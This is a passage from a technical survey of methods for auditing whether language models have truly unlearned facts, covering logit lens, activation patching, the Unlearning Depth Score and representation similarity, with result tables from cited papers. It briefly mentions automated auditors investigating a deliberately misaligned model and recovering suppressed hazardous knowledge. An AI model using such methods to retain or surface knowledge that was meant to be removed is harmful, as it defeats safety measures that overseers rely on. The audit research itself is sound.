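| MEMIT, lower the answer's probability | 39.2 | 42.5 |
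| MEMIT, teach a false answer | 98.6 | 89.7 |

A second method chose as candidates the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between neighbouring layers, since an answer that some layers add and others remove should show such changes. In the first setting, ROME with "dummy" on CounterFact, it found the answer 38% of the time with 20 candidates and 18% of the time with one.

Random tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 are too easy a baseline, because 20 of them would almost never include the answer. If the question asks for a country, the middle layers may favour country names, and 20 of the world's roughly 200 countries would include the right one about 10% of the time by luck. Patil and colleagues report no success rate for a model that never knew the facts. They also tuned the choice of layers and the number of tokens per layer to maximise the attack's success rate. To measure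 the effect of luck, an auditor can count how often an equally common wrong answer of the same kind appears among the candidates. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the 18% success rate with one candidate than for the 38% with 20.

They allow several candidates because someone who extracts 20 possible passwords can try them all, and a person whose address appears in a short list would hardly consider it deleted. The number of candidates to allow therefore depends on the harm, and the auditor should choose it before looking at the results.

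### Models that "pretend to forget"

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models to forget on request. The prompt contains a word between two special markers, followed by a question. If the answer is that word, the model should reply "forgot". Otherwise, it should answer normally.

When the marked word was "Paris" and the question was where to find the Eiffel Tower, the lens showed "Paris" in the middle layers, and "forgot" replaced it only in the last layer. Takashiro and colleagues concluded that the models "pretend to forget". But "Paris" was in the prompt, so a model could carry it forward without recalling anything about the tower. When they marked "Japan" instead, the lens again showed "Paris", which does suggest recall, but the model was supposed to answer that version correctly. Because the method has to keep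 the knowledge in the weights for other prompts to use, finding it there is not a failure of unlearning in the usual sense.

Takashiro and colleagues also scored how often, across layers, the answer was the lens's top token. Models tuned in all layers scored between 0.02 and 0.42, and models tuned only in the last layer scored between 0.00 and 0.05. They took the low scores as a sign of more aggressive forgetting. But tuning the last layer cannot change the hidden states that earlier layers pass to it, so those layers can't have forgotten anything. Without the same score for the untuned models, a value near zero may just mean that the lens works badly at that position.

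### RMU and the answer letters

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, applied the lens to WMDP's biology questions. At each layer of Zephyr-7B, they took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the lens scored highest as the answer. They tested RMU, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety-training method used here to train the model to favor refusals over correct answers.

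| Model | Accuracy of its own answers | Lens accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% |

In the original model, the lens could read the right letters from layer 19. After RMU, its accuracy at every layer stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. For the NPO model, the lens at its best layer was nine points more accurate than the model's own answers, and with 1,273 questions that gap is too large to be explained by picking the luckiest layer. The DPO model had the largest gap, so its middle layers still favoured many right answers that it no longer gave.

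Łucki and colleagues inferred that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than safety training does, but they still recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from the RMU model by other means. The lens shared a limitation with the four-way probe on WMDP, because it tested for the letter of the right option rather than the fact itself.

### Unlearning at a single layer

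In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) use the lens to distinguish knowledge that has been removed from knowledge that is only suppressed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. They then used RMU to remove the chemistry knowledge, changing one layer at a time and training only on English, Spanish and Portuguese. They measure lens recall, the probability that the lens assigns to the correct answer.

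| Model or edited layer | Chemistry accuracy, English | Chemistry recall, English | History and law recall, English | The same, German | The same, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12% | 23.04% | 22.42% | 22.11% | 25.06% |
| Fine-tuned | 86% | 29.39% | 32.30% | 30.71% | 30.05% |
| Layer 2 | 2% | 1.38% | 31.70% | 12.77% | 3.47% |
| Layer 9 | 2% | 1.50% | 32.16% | 30.59% | 29.64% |
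| Layer 16 | 0% | 2.41% | 32.25% | 30.62% | 29.77% |
| Layer 30 | 86% | 29.42% | 32.29% | 30.70% | 30.04% |

Editing layer 30 left chemistry recall almost unchanged, at 29.42% compared with 29.39%. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu conclude that the knowledge persists after such a late edit. It does, but the model's own accuracy also stayed at 86%, so the edit failed and the lens added no information. An edit at layer 30 would not change a lens reading from layer 9, one of the two places they chose to monitor, even if it suppressed every answer.

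Editing layer 2 did wide damage, mostly in languages outside the unlearning data. Recall on history and law fell from 30.05% to 3.47% in Hindi but only from 32.30% to 31.70% in English. The lens understates the harm in English, where accuracy on those subjects dropped from 84% to 63%.

At layers 9 and 16, chemistry recall collapsed while the rest held up, which Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu call genuine removal. Before fine-tuning, the model answered only 12% of the English chemistry questions correctly, yet its recall was 23.04%. Forgetting the fine-tuning should return recall to about that level, but it fell to 1.50%. RMU's random target direction will usually give very little probability to any particular answer when read through the lens, so the low recall may show only that RMU reached its training target. Recall is also an insensitive measure, since fine-tuning raised accuracy by 74 points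 but recall by only six.

### Choosing what counts as a hit

Most forgotten facts don't fit in one token. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Reading only the first token can produce false hits, because many answers may start with the same token.

The alternative is to test the answer one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens in the prompt. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this on TOFU in *TULIP*, and record the earliest layer at which the lens ranks the correct token first and keeps it first in every later layer. They use that layer to decide where to unlearn, so the lens would not be an independent test of their own model.

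Supplying the earlier tokens of an answer makes the later ones easy to guess. For instance, almost any model would predict "Fiction" after "Historical". In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a retain-only Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted 61% of the forget-set answer tokens without having been trained on the forget set. An auditor who counted every token would mostly be counting grammar, repeated names and lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues kept only the tokens that the retain-only model got wrong when they studied where answers form, and a lens audit can do the same.

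A model may also represent the answer with a different word. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) studied models that reason in encoded text and found that the lens's likely token in intermediate to late layers matched the English translation of the word the model was about to complete. A search for the German "Lissabon" could therefore miss "Lisbon". The list of accepted tokens should include translations, synonyms, and spelling and capitalisation variants. The wrong answers used for comparison need lists of the same length, because a longer list produces more accidental matches.

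Lens readings are least reliable in early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers for this reason. That is sensible for studying outputs, but in an unlearning audit it would leave about two thirds of a 32-layer model unexamined. A tuned lens extends the usable range to earlier layers. Where it also fails, a trained probe with all the necessary controls is better.

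### From activations to sentences

Newer tools describe a hidden state in sentences, which would avoid the limit of one token at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one such tool at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows beforehand what an activation encodes, so researchers check the description by comparing the rebuilt activation with the original. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform that hosts the tool, credits earlier activation-to-text methods and says the main difference is that the two models are trained together mostly without supervision.

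Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated auditors given these descriptions beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to its training data. They have released trained autoencoders for popular open models, which an auditor could try on an unlearned model derived from one of those models.

The verbalizer brings back a problem that the lens avoids. It is a language model, so it can add its own knowledge to the description. If an activation encodes only the topic, Harry Potter, a verbalizer built from the original model might mention Hogwarts from its own memory, and the second model might rebuild the activation equally well with or without that detail. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, and it recommends validating repeated themes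 independently before treating them as audit findings.

With TOFU, an auditor could keep the verbalizer from answering from its own memory by building it from a copy of the model that predates the TOFU fine-tuning and so never encountered the invented authors. If the verbalizer then named the right profession for a forgotten author's father more often than it did on activations from the retain-only model, the detail would very likely have come from the activation.

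## Transplanting hidden states into a second model

The original model's layers already turn hidden states into answers, so an auditor can insert a hidden state from the unlearned model into the original and check whether the remaining layers still produce the forgotten answer. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples. It can also use information that only later layers convert into a word, which the logit lens cannot.

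Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another. Most researchers use one model and two prompts. Kim and colleagues describe an example in which the model reads "The Space Needle is located in" with noise added to the subject, and the researcher restores hidden states from a clean run to see which ones bring back the answer "Seattle".

An unlearning audit instead keeps the prompt fixed and uses two models. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced the two-model version to study how models keep track of which object is in which box. Llama-7B got 66% of these questions right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. The experiment copied the output of one group of attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens, into Llama-7B. Copying from either fine-tuned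 model closed the whole gap. The copied outputs worked without translation, although fine-tuning could have changed the directions that carry the information.

A second model can also be a cleaner source of hidden states than a second prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models trained on contradictory biographies of the same person. It takes its hidden states from a model trained on one consistent biography per person, because a prompt about someone unfamiliar may not trigger recall and a prompt about someone similar may get mixed up with the target.

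In the four-layer toy model from the discussion of the logit lens, unlearning changed only layer 4, and the unlearned model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.02. If an auditor copies the unlearned model's hidden state after layer 3 into the original model, the original's layer 4 gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.97, the same as when the original runs on its own hidden state.

Patching works best between closely related models. On TOFU, the original, unlearned and retain-only models all descend from one pretrained model, so their hidden states mostly use the same directions. Unrelated models need a trained adapter, which makes the results harder to trust. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used adapters to join parts of different image networks and sometimes got high accuracy even when the joined layers came from very different depths. They suspect that the adapters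 were finding new vectors that happened to produce the right output, rather than reproducing the receiving layers' normal inputs.

### Which model should receive the states

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, moved activations from the original Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B into unlearned versions of each. They focused on the MLP, the part of each layer that researchers think stores most facts. It computes coefficients and uses them to weight a fixed set of value vectors. Hong and colleagues measured recovery by how close the unlearned model's next-token scores came to the original's, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect match.

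Restoring the original value vectors, five layers at a time, recovered less than 0.001. Restoring the coefficients and the attention outputs together recovered more than 0.9 in the best case. Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning had left the stored knowledge intact and changed how the model retrieves it.

Neither result establishes that by itself. The restored activations come from the original model and can already encode its answer, so high recovery in late layers is unsurprising. Restoring the value vectors might do little even if unlearning had damaged them, because the coefficients that select them were still suppressed. A test of what the unlearned model holds has to use that model's own hidden states.

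### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this test into a score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (knowledge erased to the level of the retain-only model). The original model receives the states in both stages.

They first split each TOFU answer into a prefix and a key phrase, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of" and "Historical Fiction". The models process the question, prefix and phrase in a single pass, so they predict each token from the correct preceding tokens. The original model's log-probabilities for the phrase are the reference.

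1. **Stage one** runs the retain-only model on the same text. At one layer, Lee, Kim and Jo copy its hidden states into the original at the positions that predict the phrase, and let the original's later layers finish. They record the average drop in log-probability per token, $\Delta^{(1)}_\ell$, and repeat this for every layer $\ell$.
2. **Stage two** does the same with the unlearned model's hidden states, giving $\Delta^{(2)}_\ell$.

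A large $\Delta^{(1)}_\ell$ means that the original's state at that layer carries something useful that the retain-only model's state lacks. Layers where it is 0.05 or less drop out, because dividing by such small numbers would mostly amplify noise. On average, about 11 of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B remain. Each remaining layer gets a layer erasure ratio:

$$r_\ell=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta^{(2)}_\ell}{\Delta^{(1)}_\ell},\,0,\,1\right).$$

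Clipping sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. Before clipping, the ratio is one minus the share remaining from the worked probe audit, calculated with log-probabilities instead of accuracies. The score for one question weights each layer by its stage-one drop:

$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(1)}_\ell\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{(1)}_\ell}.$$

The weights cancel the denominators of the ratios, so each question's score is the total stage-two drop, clipped layer by layer, divided by the total stage-one drop. A model's score is the average over questions. Stage one needs to run only once, however many unlearned models the auditor compares. Stage two takes about 19 seconds per model at 1 billion parameters and three minutes at 8 billion.

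### A worked example

One of the models Lee, Kim and Jo tested was trained with a method called IdkDPO to prefer "I don't know" to the original answers. They list these values for a question whose key phrase is "historical fiction". The last column applies the same ratio to logit-lens readings, which pass every model's hidden state through the original model's unembedding.

| Layer | Drop with retain-only state | Drop with unlearned state | Patching ratio | Lens ratio |
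|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The negative drop at layer 7 counts as zero, so these five layers give

$$\frac{0+0.039+0.088+0.299+0.436}{0.053+0.346+0.838+1.299+1.713}=\frac{0.862}{4.249}\approx 0.20 .$$

The reported score of 0.209 also includes the layers missing from the table. The logit lens scores the same example at 0.801. An auditor would conclude that unlearning had removed most of the fact if they used the lens, but about a fifth of it if they used patching.

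A shift in the hidden state can produce such a gap without removing anything. Suppose a middle-layer state consists of two numbers. The unembedding uses only the second number, which is the score of the right answer. A later layer of the original model adds twice the first number to the second.

| Source of the state | State | Score through the lens | Score after the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
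| Original | (3, 1) | 1 | 7 |
| Unlearned | (3, −1) | −1 | 5 |
| Retain-only | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Unlearning has changed the second number but not the first. Measured through the lens, the unlearned model has lost 2 points and the retain-only model has lost 1, so the ratio is clipped to 1. Measured after the later layer, the unlearned model has lost 2 points and the retain-only model has lost 7, a ratio of 0.29. The real example has the same pattern. At layer 13, the drop measured through the lens is 2.465 for the unlearned model and only 0.926 for the retain-only model. Unlearning can't remove more knowledge of a fact than the model had, so the excess drop must come from the state having moved.

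The two methods agree at layer 15 because it is the last layer. Only the normalisation and the unembedding remain, so patching there is the same as using the lens. The result is also close to the unlearned model's own output. Assuming natural logarithms, a drop of 0.436 means the unlearned model gives each token of "historical fiction" about 65% of the original's probability on average, compared with 18% for the retain-only model. The unlearned model learned to refuse the question, but its output reveals most of the fact once the auditor supplies the start of the answer. The last layer makes up 40% of the weight in the table, so the score is partly a test of the model's output.

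### Comparison with 19 other metrics

To check whether the score detects knowledge, Lee, Kim and Jo used Dorna and colleagues' test on 30 models that had learned the forget-set facts and 30 that had not. They then took 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods and varied settings, and tested how stable each metric is after compressing the weights to 4 bits or retraining the model on the forget set for one pass. A metric should stay the same after compression, and after retraining it should change by as much as it does for the retain-only model. Both stability scores have a maximum of 1.

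| Metric | AUC | Stability, compression | Stability, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth Ratio (preference for true over false answers) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| ROUGE (text overlap) | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Fisher information (sensitivity of individual weights) | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA (similarity of hidden-state geometry) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

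With 30 models in each group, the standard error of an AUC above 0.9 is roughly 0.02 to 0.04. The score's lead over Truth Ratio and the logit lens could therefore be chance, but its lead over Fisher information and CKA is too large to be chance. Retraining separates the top three metrics more clearly. However, the stability figures don't all cover the same models, because each metric's figure includes only the useful models that counted as unlearned under that metric.

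Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that a stable score lets developers skip the compression and retraining tests. That goes further than their results, which concern how much the score changes. An auditor would also want to know whether the forgotten answers stay forgotten after high-scoring models are retrained.

The cut-off that best separates the two groups of 30 is 0.77. When Lee, Kim and Jo chose the best settings for each unlearning method without using their depth score, only two of the eight methods exceeded this cut-off. UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the right token suppressed, scored 0.871, and AltPO, which trains it to prefer invented alternative answers, scored 0.816. SimNPO scored 0.739, RMU 0.667 and NPO 0.619. UNDIAL's model still scored only 0.091 on membership tests, where 1 would match the retain-only model. A model can therefore have a high depth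 score and still show traces of training on the forget set.

Another check used models trained on part of the forget set. The one trained without 10% of it scored 0.153, and the one trained without half scored 0.496. These results help to rule out the concern about stage one that states from any separately trained model might disrupt the original, regardless of which facts that model has learned. The first model had learned 90% of the facts in its own training run. Even if its entire score came from those facts, they would average only 0.17, far below the 1.0 that defines the retain-only level.

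### Without a retain-only model

If no retain-only model exists, an auditor can run stage two alone and average the drops over all layers and questions. Across the 150 models, the ranking by this average had a correlation of 0.994 with the ranking by the full score. Stage one supplies the same denominators for every model, so the ranking depends mostly on stage two, which helps explain the close agreement.

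The shortened version is good for choosing between unlearning methods, but not for determining whether any of them worked. In the example above, a drop of 0.436 at the last layer means about 25% erasure because the retain-only model's drop is 1.713. If the retain-only model's drop were also 0.436, the same reading would mean complete erasure. No retain-only model exists for WMDP, so an auditor could only rank the methods there.

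### Differences between questions

For one model trained to answer "I don't know", Lee, Kim and Jo report very different scores for different kinds of question:

| Key phrase | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |

They suggest that training on "I don't know" changes deeper layers when it acts as a negation of the answer, as it does for "yes" or "no" but not for a name or a title. The way they split the answers offers a simpler explanation. A yes-or-no answer starts with its key phrase, so the patched position is where the model either answers or refuses. For most other questions, the prefix has already started the answer, so the model can no longer refuse. The 0.624 may therefore measure how strongly the model refuses, and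 the facts may be equally intact in every row.

### Limits of the score

Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score only on TOFU, and mostly on a 1-billion-parameter model. The score needs short key phrases, and they leave open how to extend it to long passages or to answers that take several steps of reasoning.

Clipping the ratio at 1 hides over-unlearning. A state that disrupts the original model twice as much as the retain-only model's state also gets a ratio of 1, so the score can't distinguish a model that lacks the fact from one whose hidden states are broken. This is especially concerning for RMU, which displaces hidden states by design. Reporting the unclipped ratios would expose such cases, and Lee, Kim and Jo also recommend checking the model's general abilities.

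The layer-by-layer results also don't show where the model stores a fact. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching finds where information starts to affect the output during a run, which may be well after the weights that supplied it.

### When the recipient already knows the answer

The original model still encodes the forgotten facts, so it may supply an answer that the transplanted state doesn't contain. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more general method and acknowledges the same problem. A Patchscope inserts a hidden state into a different prompt designed to elicit the information of interest, in the same model or another one. For example, an auditor could replace the state at "x" in "The largest city in x" with the state at the end of "United States". The logit lens is a special case that inserts the state at the last layer.

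With GPT-J as both source and recipient, Patchscopes beat linear probes on six of 12 kinds of fact and did worse on one. On companies' chief executives, Patchscopes scored 47.8% and the probes scored 5.0%. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J could already complete, so the transplanted state may have carried only the company's name, and the recipient's later layers may have supplied the chief executive.

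Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by controlling which model was trained on the facts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented people with invented attributes, then used Patchscopes to interpret its hidden states with a second model that had not been trained on those facts. None of the second model's answers were correct. In another version of the experiment, with more people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, they trained both models on the facts.

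| Who knows the facts | Accuracy across six attributes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source and reader | 18% to 47% | 35% |
| Reader only | 24% to 50% | 37% |

The reader's accuracy was no higher when the source model knew the facts than when it didn't. Much of that accuracy may be luck, because the reader got one attempt per layer and any correct attempt counted. Either way, a correct answer from a reader that knows the facts was no evidence that the source knew them. The reader's zero in the first test is not evidence that the source lacked the facts either, because the source knew them.

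In both Patchscopes and the Unlearning Depth Score, the recipient can retrieve the fact on its own, but the Unlearning Depth Score partly protects against this. Its copied states cover only the positions that predict the answer. The states at the author's name, earlier in the prompt, are still the original model's, and later layers can retrieve the fact from them. This probably explains why the first six layers in the worked example had no usable baseline, since enough layers remained after the swap to retrieve the fact. The protection comes from stage one, where the recipient can retrieve the fact in the same way. If it can do so whichever model the state comes from, both drops are small and the layer loses its weight.

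That correction fails if the unlearned state holds a cue that the retain-only state lacks. Suppose layer 2 of a model writes a code for Ana Duarte, and layer 3 converts the code into "Lisbon". An unlearning method destroys the conversion but leaves the code. Patching the unlearned state into the original model after layer 2 still produces "Lisbon", because the original's layer 3 is intact. The score at that layer would show zero erasure, although the unlearned model can no longer convert the code into the city.

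### A recipient that never learned the facts

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by making the retain-only model the recipient, in what they call a hijacking experiment. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU (the original model) and another on TOFU without 10 of its 200 authors (the retain-only model). For each token of a forget-set answer, they ran the retain-only model on the question and the correct earlier tokens, replaced its hidden state at the last position with the original model's state from the same layer, and ran the remaining layers.

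With the transplanted states, the retain-only model predicted 100% of the tokens correctly, up from 61%. It had never been trained on these authors and computed everything else in the run itself, so the missing information must have come from the transplanted states.

Kim and colleagues use this result to divide the model's work into two stages. During formation, the earlier layers link the question to the answer and write the answer into the hidden state. During readout, the later layers turn that state into a word, which even a model that never learned the fact can do. They place the boundary at the earliest layer for which transplants from that layer and every later one succeed. Its position varied widely among the tokens that the retain-only model got wrong, so testing a single layer would miss many facts. The logit lens located the boundary more accurately than the tuned lens, perhaps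 because a trained lens can predict the answer before the model has finished forming it.

The 100% result has two limitations for an audit. First, the transplanted states came from the original model, which is known to contain the facts, so an auditor would still have to repeat the experiment with states from an unlearned model. Second, success at the last layers is nearly guaranteed, because only the normalisation and the unembedding remain after the last layer, and these are almost identical in two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor. The recipient therefore repeats the source model's prediction. The earliest layer at which the transplant works is more informative than success at the last layers.

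An auditor could therefore take only the tokens that the retain-only model gets wrong and compare the effect of transplanting hidden states at each layer from the original model, the unlearned model, and a second retain-only model trained with a different random seed. Suppose that at layer 20 the original's states correct 80% of these tokens, the unlearned model's correct 50%, and the second retain-only model's correct 5%. The unlearned model then keeps $(50-5)/(80-5)$, or 60%, of the original's advantage at that layer. If it outputs few of these tokens correctly, its later layers are suppressing answers it still forms.

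A low figure would be harder to interpret, because unlearning may have changed the states in a way that stops the retain-only model from decoding them. Running the same states through the original model helps narrow down the explanation. If neither model recovers the fact, it may be gone, or the states may be too distorted for either model to decode. If only the original model recovers it, the states may hold a cue like Ana Duarte's code, which is useful only to a model that has already learned the answer.

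## Comparing the unlearned model with its original

An auditor who has both the original and the unlearned model can also measure how much unlearning changed. They can compare the models' weights, or the hidden states that the two models compute for the same text. This needs no labelled answers and shows which layers changed most. It is harder to tell whether the targeted knowledge was removed, because a fact can survive a large change or be deleted by a small one.

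### CKA, principal components and Fisher information

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the most common way to compare hidden states. The auditor runs $n$ texts through both models and collects the hidden states from one layer, one row per text, in a matrix $X$ for the original and $Y$ for the unlearned model. After subtracting each model's average hidden state from its rows, the auditor computes

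$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}.$$

Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of the hidden states for two texts, so the matrix is a table of how similar the states are for each pair of texts. The numerator multiplies the two models' tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator corrects for the tables' overall size. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if the products sum to 0. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all of one model's states doesn't change CKA, so it is suitable for comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates don't correspond. CKA also can't detect a displacement that is the same for every text, because it subtracts the averages.

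CKA depends mostly on the directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. For example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 10 for a novelist and −10 for a poet, and the second is 1 for an author born in Lisbon and −1 for one born in Oslo. The test set has one author of each combination. If unlearning sets the second number to zero, the birthplace is gone from the hidden state, but CKA is 0.99995. If unlearning sets the first number to zero instead, a probe can still read every birthplace, but CKA falls to 0.01.

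*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds measures based on principal components, the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal components of the original and unlearned models' hidden states. In the two-number example, it is 1 when the birthplace is gone and 0 when it is intact, so it fails in the same way as CKA. If the top two components have nearly equal variance, a tiny change can also swap their order and make the similarity drop.

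PCA shift measures how far the hidden states have moved in the plane of the original model's first two principal components, and the mean PCA distance averages that distance over all layers. Both can detect a displacement shared by all the states, which CKA ignores, but they miss movement outside that plane, and the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model have thousands of dimensions. The distance also has no fixed scale, so values from different models are hard to compare.

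Fisher information concerns the weights. For each weight $w_i$, Xu and colleagues average the squared gradient over the test texts $x_k$:

$$F_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial\log p(x_k)}{\partial w_i}\right)^{2}.$$

A large Fisher information value for a weight means that a small change to the weight would noticeably change the probability of the text. The measure can detect that some weights have stopped affecting the output, but not information that the output doesn't depend on. It also changes when knowledge is only suppressed. For example, if the probability of the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the squared derivative of its log-probability with respect to that token's score rises from $0.1^2=0.01$ to $0.9^2=0.81$, even if everything before the last step is unchanged. In the comparison by Lee, Kim and Jo, both CKA and Fisher information were much worse than activation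 patching at distinguishing models that had learned the forget set from models that had not.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether it also damages performance on the retain set and whether brief fine-tuning restores performance on the forgotten data. They made the language models Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn paper abstracts, computer code or mathematics problems, using gradient ascent, NPO, random labels and variants of these.

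After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. CKA and PCA similarity stayed close to 1 at every layer, and fine-tuning once on the forget set restored most of the accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change to the weights near the output can sharply alter the model's predicted probabilities without disturbing earlier layers.

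The results varied more after 100 requests in a row. The table gives accuracies in percent for gradient ascent on Yi-6B. Relearning means fine-tuning on all the forget sets combined.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | Mean PCA distance, forget text | Mean PCA distance, retain text | Forget-set accuracy, relearned | Retain-set accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 80.8 | 65.2 |
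| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 133.2 | 121.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

All three models appear badly damaged from their outputs, since accuracy on the retain set had also fallen below 15%. The PCA distance, measured before any relearning, separates the two models that recover from the one that doesn't. The recovery in the first two rows is also good evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. Relearning used only forget-set text, yet retain-set accuracy returned almost to its original 65.5%, and a short run on other documents is unlikely to have taught the model that much from scratch.

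The evidence is weaker for the forget set itself, because Xu and colleagues did not fine-tune a retain-only model for comparison. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from new learning. A model unlearned with a variant of NPO reached 83.8% after relearning, five percentage points above the original model.

The distance is also nearly as large on retain text as on forget text. At the highest learning rate, it therefore measures general destruction of the model rather than successful unlearning. An auditor would want a measure that is large only on forget text.

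Xu and colleagues came closest to this with WAGLE, which restricts the update to the most influential weights. When they used it with GradDiff on 50 unlearning requests, forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after relearning, but retain-set accuracy also fell, to 55.9%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", but they used only retain-set text for relearning. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

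The PCA distance on forget text was 11.8 for this model, which recovered little after relearning from text other than the forget set. The distance was almost the same, 11.5, in the table's second row, where recovery was complete after relearning from the forget set. Xu and colleagues say that the distance predicts recovery under a fixed relearning procedure, and these two cases show why the procedure must be fixed.

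### Image classifiers against retrained ones

Distance from the original model doesn't show whether unlearning brought a model closer to one trained without the forgotten data. Yong and colleagues therefore measured CKA against ten retain-only classifiers trained without one CIFAR-10 class. They also measured how fast each network relearned that class from five images, by counting the passes through the data it took to reach 90% accuracy on the class.

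| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 0.916 | not applicable |
| Retain-only | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 44–48, in 7 of 10 networks |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 15–16, in 2 of 3 runs |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 | never, in 3 runs |

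SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and POUR-D is designed to change the network's internal features. Amnesiac is an older method that, like SSD, is designed mainly to change the outputs.

Two retain-only networks have an average CKA of only 0.80 with each other on the forgotten class, so that is the realistic target for an unlearned network. SSD raised the original network's CKA with the retain-only networks from 0.580 to 0.603, about a tenth of the way to the target, and SCRUB lowered it. All seven methods that Yong and colleagues tested left the forgotten-class CKA outside the range of the retain-only networks.

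The relearning results make it hard to treat a low CKA as a sign of residual knowledge. Amnesiac has by far the lowest value in the table, but its networks never relearned the class, so the low similarity may mean that the method damaged the features. SSD and POUR-D are much closer to the retain-only networks, but they relearned the class faster than those networks and kept higher accuracy on the other classes. Their faster relearning is better evidence that some knowledge of the class survived. SCRUB's fast recovery isn't comparable, because its accuracy on the other classes dropped to zero.

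Yong and colleagues also checked whether unlearning moved the average hidden state in the same direction as retraining. On the forgotten class, the cosine between the two movements was 0.925 for SCRUB, close to the 0.956 for a held-out retain-only network. Part of this agreement arises because both movements are measured from the same original average, which gives them a shared component wherever they end up. On the other classes, the cosine was 0.543 for the held-out network and −0.280 for SCRUB, so SCRUB moved the retained classes in a different direction from retraining.

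### Where similarity and behaviour part ways

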